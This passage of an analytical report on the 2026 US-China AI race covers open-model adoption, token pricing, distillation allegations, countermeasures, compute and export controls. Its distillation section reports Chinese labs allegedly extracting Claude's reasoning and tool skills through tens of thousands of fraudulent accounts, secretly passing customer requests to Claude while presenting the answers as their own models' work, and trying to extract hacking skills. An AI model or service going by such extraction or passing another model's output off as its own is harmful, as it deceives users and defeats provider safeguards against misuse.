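Nemotron's scores are suspiciously low for a model that scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index in July. It may be bad at long tasks, or Amazon's setup may not have suited it. Either way, K3.1 Pro leads the other open models but is still behind the frontier. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as much as K3.1 Pro on two of the public tests, and more than five times as much on Amazon's longest tasks.

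### Downloads and derived models

China's lead in downloads is older and clearer. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted downloads of open language models from Hugging Face since November 2023. Chinese models had overtaken American ones by August 2025 and were more than 400 million downloads ahead by March 2026.

The ATOM Report and Interconnects share much of their data, so neither independently confirms the other. A separate study, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, also found a Chinese lead. It counted 2.7 billion downloads for China (44.2%) and 1.7 billion for the United States (27.9%), according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Xinhua later reported a similar share for China, 41%.

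Download totals vary widely depending on what people count. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads for Qwen alone, and China's industry ministry has claimed more than 10 billion for all Chinese open models, according to People's Daily. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads in 2026 for Google and 227 million for Meta.

Download counts are also weak evidence of use. Somebody may try a model once and delete it, and automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly, while a company can serve millions of customers from a single download.

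Derived models are better evidence, because each one shows that somebody adapted the original. Counterpoint Research reported in July 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged "Qwen". Alibaba reported more than 300,000 in August. Qwen can hardly have gained that many in a few weeks, so Alibaba probably used a broader definition.

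Some of the derivatives are substantial projects. Singapore's national AI programme adapted Qwen into a model for South-East Asian languages. DeepSeek made small versions of R1 by training four Qwen models and two Llama models on R1's reasoning. The American company Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, says its model Inkling largely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3.

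Nvidia has become the biggest contributor of new repositories among the large technology companies, according to Hugging Face (2026), but this has not given the United States the lead in downloads.

### Use on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to hundreds of models, publishes how many tokens each processes. In August 2026, eight of its ten busiest models had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek also overtook Google in weekly text requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

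Newcomers can rise quickly. Gul reports that Xiaomi, better known for phones, released its first MiMo model in 2025 and accounted for nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens within 12 months. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 reached the top three in the month of its release.

People's Daily reported that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 November, their 29th week in first place. That is about 17 trillion a day. The same article put token use within China at more than 500 trillion a day, about 29 times as much.

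OpenRouter is therefore a small and unusual sample. Its users want to switch easily between models, often to save money. The data exclude companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic or run Qwen on their own servers. The rankings are good evidence of what price-conscious developers choose, but they cannot show that Chinese models do most of the world's AI work.

Counting tokens also favours cheap models. Suppose Chinese models process 60% of the tokens at $3 per million, and American models process the rest at $30. The Chinese models would then earn only 13% of the revenue.

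Mozilla's survey of developers, which covered open models from every country, found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models were used in finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this gap to a lack of good tools for running open models rather than to the models themselves.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

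Nathan Lambert, who has visited several Chinese laboratories, thinks most of them are trying to build the best model they can, much like OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote in Interconnects that they published their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley, where few people would have paid for an unknown Chinese service.

Open weights also help with customers who do not want to send their data to China. A bank can run Kimi on its own servers, so Moonshot never sees what its staff type. Even so, the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach, according to an Axios report that Lambert quotes.

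A shortage of chips is another reason to release a model's weights. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi K3, but other companies could run the model once they had the weights. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes this as turning other companies' computing power into a competitive advantage. Moonshot can also earn money when other companies run the model, through the revenue share in its licence.

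President Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, the same week Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Lambert knew of no senior Chinese leader who had discussed the subject in public before. He thinks officials want AI to spread first and expect profits later, as happened with solar panels and electric cars.

OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose from publishing their weights. They sell access to their best models at high prices, and Counterpoint Research points out that anyone with the weights could offer the same product for less. Safety is another reason to withhold them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company judged in September 2026 that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI can watch for misuse and block users only while the model runs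 on servers it controls.

The American companies that publish weights mostly make their money from other businesses. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Amazon rents out servers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for the United States to lower barriers to open models so that it could compete better with China (Reuters, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). Even so, the licence for Meta's Muse Spark Open limits commercial use.

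### Chinese models that stayed closed

Chinese companies do not release the weights of all their models. Alibaba traditionally offered its largest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its cloud business, while giving away the smaller ones. Qwen3.7-Max, the leading Chinese model of May 2026, was closed. ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the Chinese model in Stanford's comparison, was also closed, and its Arena rating was 10 points higher than that of the best open-weight model.

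In the summer of 2026 China seemed to be moving toward both restricting and opening access to its models. Officials met leading technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). Xi gave his speech later that month, and in August Alibaba broke with its habit by publishing Qwen3.8-Max, but it kept Qwen4-Max closed in November.

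Alibaba's decision looks more like a return to its old policy than the start of a general move away from open weights, since Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro less than two weeks earlier. But the Chinese lead in open weights could shrink quickly. If Moonshot also kept its next flagship closed, an American model might soon be the best one available for download, even if Chinese research had not slowed.

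### Prices per token and per task

Chinese models became known for being cheap, but how much they save depends on the task. In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive.

This is partly because developers charge different rates for different kinds of token. V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's $0.75. V4 Pro's output was cheaper, at $3.48 against $4.50, and so was its cached input (text the model has already processed and can reuse), at $0.0145 against $0.075. The two invented tasks below show how much this matters, even when both models use the same number of tokens.

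| Task | New input | Cached input | Output | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise long documents | 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 | $0.21 | $0.12 |
| Fix a program in many steps | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | $0.12 | $0.18 |

V4 Pro costs 74% more for the first task and 34% less for the second. CAISI compared only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out failed attempts, which customers usually pay for too.

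Prices for Chinese models rose in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, much more than K2.6. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level, which Mozilla calls the first increase in the list price of an open model. Moonshot then priced K3.1 Pro lower than K3, at $2 and $10. Willison noted that OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.1 Sol.

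American open models can now be cheaper than Chinese ones. Ergo's output tokens cost $3 per million, 70% less than K3.1 Pro's, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. But the average task on Amazon's AI SWE benchmark cost $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with K3.1 Pro, a saving of only 11%. If those averages include failed attempts, each solved task cost $2.16 with Ergo and $2.70 with K3.1 Pro, a saving of 20%.

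Open weights still put pressure on prices, because any company with enough chips can offer the same model for less than its developer does. That helps customers but makes it harder for the developer to recover the cost of training.

### Does wide use matter more than the frontier?

Some analysts think the country whose models spread furthest will gain more than the country with the best model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that low prices and open weights have created a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models.

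The argument is strongest for routine business tasks, such as processing invoices. Once an open model is good enough for such a task, a better closed model adds little, and a company can adapt the open one to its own data. Lambert expects this use to spread slowly but thinks it could eventually outgrow the market for closed models.

Whether adoption improves the next Chinese model is less clear. Moonshot can study what outsiders publish about Kimi, but it does not see how people use copies on other companies' servers. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own coding tools and may be able to train directly on what works for users. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert calls this the first clear technical area where closed laboratories could dominate.

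He also finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores. This fits one of Mozilla's comparisons, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time at finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%.

The main reply to the diffusion argument is that the most valuable work keeps shifting to new tasks. Interconnects observes that people still pay for the best closed models because these keep making new tasks possible, while open models are always catching up on old ones. A laboratory looking for new drugs, or a government that urgently needs to fix its software, might pay ten times as much for a model that succeeds where a cheaper one fails.

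Dangerous uses do not always require the strongest model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported, in a study listed under its *Open-weight models*, that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. An attacker who can do that with a free download may not need a closed model that is months ahead.

China's lead in adoption may not last either. Lambert predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese developers of open models would be the first to struggle for funding, perhaps before the end of the year. He also expected the United States to slowly begin regaining users in early 2027. The later releases from Meta and Amazon make this second prediction more plausible, but developers who have built products on Qwen may not switch just because an American model scores a few points higher.

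## Distillation from American models

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

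### How one model learns from another

Distillation uses one model, the teacher, to train another, the student. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, usually a stronger model, and saves its answers. The developer then discards the bad answers and trains the student to produce the rest. How much the student can learn depends on what the teacher's output contains.

The most informative output is the teacher's full list of probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 6% and everything else 4%. Training then adjusts the student to make this sum over all tokens as small as possible:

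loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

The student learns that the answer is Canberra, and also that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Oslo. If the developer has only the teacher's text, the formula treats "Canberra" as 100% and everything else as zero, so the student learns less from each example. Companies with closed models generally do not give customers the full probabilities, so the dispute with China is about other kinds of output.

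Text answers are the easiest to collect, but reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before it answers, are more valuable. A student model learns little about how to solve hard mathematics problems from final answers alone, while traces show which approaches the teacher model tried and how it corrected its mistakes. American companies therefore hide or summarise their models' traces.

A teacher model can also score answers that the student writes itself, and reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Because the student is not copying the teacher, it can find solutions that the teacher would not have written, as long as the teacher scores them highly.

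AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as DeepSeek did when it trained small models on R1's reasoning. The dispute is over distilling another company's models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, calls distillation "legitimate" when developers use it to make smaller, more efficient models, but objects to covert copying on an industrial scale, Axios reported.

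The law on distillation is less clear than the companies' terms. Reuters noted that distillation is not illegal, and *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation.

### The allegations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in late January 2025, when it said it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish any. On 12 February 2026, it sent the US House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect American models' outputs automatically, according to The News.

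Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for about four fifths of the exchanges. All three wanted Claude's reasoning or its skill at using tools. DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader and had it write acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics.

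In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026).

In an April memo, the White House accused mostly China-based groups of industrial-scale distillation. On 22 July, six days after the release of Kimi K3, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. Anthropic's head of public policy thanked him and called such distillation "industrial espionage", according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT.

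On 8 September three US security agencies said of six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", CyberScoop reported. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns but did not say it had directed them, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

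That month Anthropic also published much larger counts in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table compares them with the February figures. All the counts are minimums, and the daily averages are calculated from the September counts.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
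| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | | |

Anthropic also accused a seventh company, SenseTime, without giving a count. Not every exchange became training data. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some ordinary customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

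If this is true, some people who praised Kimi or DeepSeek may have been using Claude. That possibility is a good reason to test the downloaded weights rather than the developer's own service.

### What the companies and Beijing replied

The accused companies have said very little. According to TechInformed, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when Anthropic's accusations appeared in February. Moonshot did not answer questions about Kratsios's statement, and none of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment.

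DeepSeek wrote in the later revision of its R1 paper that the data for V3's base model came from ordinary web pages and e-books, without any synthetic data. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. This account addresses the accusation about V3's pretraining, but not the later accusations about Claude.

Beijing has denied the charges and defended the practice. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on 27 July, said the accusations lacked evidence. It pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September, the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) called distillation a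 "neutral technical method" that developers use worldwide and accused Washington of double standards.

The charge of double standards is only partly fair. R1's licence lets anyone use the model, so an American company may train on R1's answers, but a Chinese company that trains on Claude's answers does so without permission. Still, American companies are in an awkward position when they insist on permission. Alon Yamin, the head of the plagiarism-detection company Copyleaks, noted that critics say many American models were trained on copyrighted works without the owners' consent.

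### What evidence is public

Anthropic has explained some of the reasons for its accusations. Technical data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, for example, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its product plans. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its identification of the companies, though it competes with all of them and wants stricter export controls.

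Kratsios published no evidence about Kimi K3. Anthropic's September account supports the broader claim that Moonshot trained on Claude, but Anthropic reported that Moonshot's redirected requests went overwhelmingly to Opus models. The only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic describes there was by Z.ai, which tried to extract the model's hacking skills and gave up. The public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is therefore stronger than the evidence that it distilled Fable.

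Some evidence of distillation comes from Chinese researchers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported training an Alibaba model on 10,750 examples in two languages, which they made by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

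These papers make a blanket denial hard to believe. But the projects they describe are fairly small, and a published experiment with 10,750 examples does not show that a company secretly collected millions.

### How much does the student gain?

None of the accusers has published an estimate of how much weaker the Chinese models would be without distillation. Anthropic says its own experiments produced "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gives no scores.

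DeepSeek's R1 paper gives scores for two ways of improving a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. One version learned through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, while the other only imitated answers from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
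| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model beat the other version on all four tests, by more than 25 points on AIME. It also came within 10 points of R1, a model about 20 times its size. Distillation can save a developer a lot of work. But the distilled model scored below R1 on every test, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

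The experiment probably overstates what a company could gain from a closed American model. DeepSeek had unlimited access to R1 and its complete reasoning, and the student was small. Kimi K3 is far larger, and a student gains less from a teacher when it is already nearly as good.

The 800,000 examples are still a useful comparison for Anthropic's counts. In the February report, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth of that number, and Moonshot's 3.4 million were more than four times it. At its average rate in the summer, Alibaba would have reached 800,000 in half a day. Even if most of the exchanges were useless, the larger campaigns could have provided enough data to matter.

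Answers from American models could not have replaced pretraining. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges had contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be 115 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost 130 times as many. A Chinese company still has to build a good base model before an American model's answers can help much.

Estimates for Kimi K3 allow a rough guess at the size of distillation's effect. Greenblatt put its pretraining about eight months behind, while most estimates of its overall lag were about five months, so Moonshot may have made up about three months in the later stages of training. Distillation would account for only part of that, since Moonshot also did its own reinforcement learning. The guess is no more reliable than those two estimates, but it suggests that K3 would have been only somewhat further behind without distillation.

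The security agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. They are correct, but the figure leaves out all other data costs too. The teacher model's answers can be cheap. At $25 per million tokens, the 115 billion tokens in the example above would cost about $2.9 million. Distillation mainly spares a developer the research that made the teacher model good.

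### Does distillation mean that China has not caught up?

Kratsios argued in his April memo that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. If so, a distilled model's abilities would be narrower than its scores suggest.

Anthropic, by contrast, says that a student model picks up the teacher's general reasoning, so it can improve even at tasks the distiller never asked about. In its experiments, distilled models became more useful for dangerous work in biology and hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about either subject. The more a student really learns, the more serious the security problem and the weaker the argument that it only does well on benchmarks.

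Where a skill came from does not change how good the model is at it. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the ECI whether or not Moonshot learned from Claude. Distillation is a reason to include held-out benchmarks and long tasks, where shallow imitation should fail. CAISI's estimates of a six to eight month lag already include results from those tests.

Distillation matters more for the forecast that China will soon take the lead, because a company cannot collect a model's answers before it has access to the model. It can start soon after the release, as MiniMax did when it redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But if a company needs one month to collect answers, one to train and one to test, even a model that equalled the original would come out three months later. The American company might also have had the original for weeks before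 releasing it.

A student can sometimes pass its teacher. Suppose a teacher solves each problem in a set 60% of the time, and a developer asks for four independent answers to every problem. The chance that at least one is right is:

1 − 0.4⁴ = 97%

If a program can pick out the correct answers, the student learns from a nearly complete set of solutions, even though the teacher would fail four times in ten. The developer can also combine several teachers and then improve the student further with reinforcement learning. Lambert adds in Interconnects that following is cheaper than inventing, so companies that focus on catching up might even end up with stronger models.

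These methods work best where answers are easy to check, such as in mathematics and programming. To stay ahead in general, a Chinese company would also have to find improvements that no American model could supply. Discussing their own experiment, the researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University similarly warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

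### Did distillation make Kimi K3?

The Decoder suggested that K3's weak hacking results could be a sign of distillation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced questions about attacks, so a set of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but few exploits. A model trained on those answers could do well on general benchmarks but badly on ExploitBench. The American models ran on ExploitBench without the safeguards that customers face.

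The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic's finding that hacking skills can transfer from unrelated exchanges counts against it. K3 also did poorly at first on FrontierMath, and Anthropic has no reason to block hard mathematics. A general weakness at difficult, unfamiliar problems would explain both results without distillation.

GLM-5.3 is a better example of what distillation might do for hacking. Anthropic says that before the model's release, Z.ai turned public collections of software flaws into hacking challenges, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. Z.ai credited reinforcement learning, which would fit Anthropic's account because a grader can supply the rewards. But nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from the American models.

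Lambert thinks distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and model design, and writes that Chinese companies "can do more than just fast following". Moonshot had published some of that work, including a new attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones). It would not have learned how to build that mechanism from the answers of an American company's model.

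Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of Arena, also saw K3 as evidence that Chinese companies "might actually just be really good at developing models" rather than merely copying American ones, The Information reported. K3 had just beaten Fable 5, the model it was allegedly distilled from, in Arena's front-end coding ranking. Imitation alone would be unlikely to produce that result, but a model that learned from Claude and then trained on its own web pages could achieve it.

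Both men spoke in July, before Anthropic reported Moonshot's 23 million exchanges, and neither had seen K3's training data. A good score cannot show where a model learned its skills. Lambert's argument about design is more persuasive than the ranking, but it does not establish how much Claude contributed to the later stages of training.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Neither Anthropic nor the security agencies have accused ByteDance. Its Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was still the highest-rated Chinese model on Arena in March 2026.

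If the ban held, a Chinese company could lead its domestic rivals, at least with Arena's voters, without copying American models. But ByteDance is far richer than Moonshot, and a smaller company might not have done the same. ByteDance, which had reportedly given up copying them, still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by a fairly clear margin, according to the manager who spoke in December.

### The countermeasures of late 2026

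American companies made distillation harder in the autumn. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes another safeguard, which ties Claude's encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it. On Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, this applied only to accounts created since 31 August, but Anthropic extended it to every account on Fable 5.2.

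Anthropic said in October that its safeguards had cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). A big campaign might still collect enough. Cuts of that size would reduce Alibaba's summer average to between about 16,000 and 160,000 exchanges a day. At those rates, Alibaba could collect 800,000 exchanges, the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, in about 5 to 50 days.

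Distillers can also switch to another model. Many Chinese companies turned to Google's newest Gemini models after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. A safeguard on Claude may therefore reduce what Chinese companies learn from Claude but not do much to reduce what they learn from American models overall.

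The government has mostly issued threats and advice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that it could impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. By mid-October it had not listed any Chinese company for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The security agencies advised AI companies to share information and to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers. The Next Web pointed out that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing it.

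By late November, some reporters expected Chinese progress to slow. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* described the combined effect of new chip rules and the companies' crackdown. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

The wider gap on the Artificial Analysis index in early December fits that forecast, but it is weak evidence that the countermeasures were working, because the new American releases and the revision of the index could also have widened it. Chinese companies could still train on answers they had collected before the autumn. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, too soon for the new safeguards to have affected most of its training.

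GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 should be more informative because their developers will have done more of the training under the new restrictions. If distillation was the main reason for China's progress and the safeguards work, these models should be noticeably further behind on release day than K3 was. But new limits on chips could also widen the gap, and a lag of about five months could mean either that distillation never mattered much or that developers had switched to distilling from Gemini instead of Claude.

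## Chips and computing power

A week after Kimi K3's release, Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that DeepSeek's founder put China's AI industry six to 18 months behind that of the US. Liang blamed a lack of computing power, not of talent. In 2024, he had told a Chinese interviewer that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

If he is right, American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, are holding Chinese models back. But Moonshot had just come within about five months of the best American models, probably with a small fraction of the computing power.

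### Training, experiments and customers

An AI company uses its chips in three ways. It first tries out designs, data and training methods in many smaller runs, then trains each new model in one long final run. After the release, it uses chips to answer customers' requests.

The final training run can be a fairly small part of a developer's total spending on computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, around $5 billion of it on research and development. Most of that $5 billion probably paid for experiments and unreleased models, not for the final training runs of released models.

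A company short of chips will usually protect the final training run, because without it there is no new model. It can postpone experiments, turn customers away for a while and put all its chips into training. DeepSeek needed only 2,048 chips for less than two months to train V3.

A shortage of chips tends to limit Chinese labs' research and their capacity to serve customers before it stops them from training a model. Moonshot had enough chips to train Kimi K3 but had to pause new subscriptions within two days of launching it. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its computing power to serve customers.

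When a company skips experiments for lack of chips, the model it is already training suffers little, but the next one may be worse or arrive later. A strong release is therefore weak evidence that its developer has enough chips.

### How much computing went into each model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written in FLOP. For models like these, one can estimate it by multiplying the parameters used for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. (Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four when training corrects it.) For DeepSeek V3:

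6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI publishes such estimates and labels each one confident, likely or speculative. The ratios in the last column follow from its figures.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | Multiple of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 1 |
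| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 88 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 125 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 17 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 1 |

GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computing power as Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 took about 120 times as much. Both ratios are based on speculative figures and could be several times too high or too low. Still, none of the three Chinese models appears to have needed as much computing power as GPT-4, which came out more than two years before two of them.

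The same formula gives rough figures for 2026. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Zvi infers from Kimi K3's design that it uses about 50 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as V4 Pro, the run took about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures are a little over twice R1's, and they leave out reinforcement learning, which may have added a lot of compute.

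There is little data for estimating the training compute of the American models of late 2026. Epoch AI lists training compute as unknown for most Claude and Gemini models, but it found that the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. If that growth continued, a successor to GPT-5 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by November 2026, and a successor to Grok 4 about 4 × 10²⁷. These figures are 40 to 400 times the estimate for Kimi K3.

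I would not put much weight on even the lower ratio.

Zvi thinks Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are near the upper end of plausible sizes for Claude Opus and the lower end for Claude Mythos, so the American models may not be vastly bigger.

Training compute is also a poor guide to quality when comparing models from different developers. R1 scored 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Grok 3 scored 138.7, although Grok 3 took 88 times as much compute to train. This is partly because R1 was a reasoning model and this version of Grok 3 was not. But GPT-5 also scored higher than Grok 4, by 150.0 to 147.4, with about an eighth of the training compute.

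### What the export controls allow

The United States first restricted sales of top AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with chips that stayed just within the rules, which the US government has since changed several times. The table compares three chips with the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, using Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Computing speed | Memory speed | Sales to China |
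|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Same, but with slower links between chips | Same | Blocked in October 2023 |
| H20 | 15% | 19% faster | Licence required from April 2025; Washington agreed that summer to grant licences |
| H200 | Same | 43% faster | President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales to approved customers |

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800 chips. The H20 is much worse for training but quite good for serving customers, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token it generates, and the H20 has fast memory. US permission to export chips did not always lead to sales, since Chinese regulators urged companies in 2025 not to buy the H20.

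The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. That range is so wide that it is hard to say how much the export controls held back Chinese developers.

Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Cornelißen cites a report in The Information that chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company named Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

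### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the US government restricted this renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced American chips to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s.

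The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, except for qualifying American-owned customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

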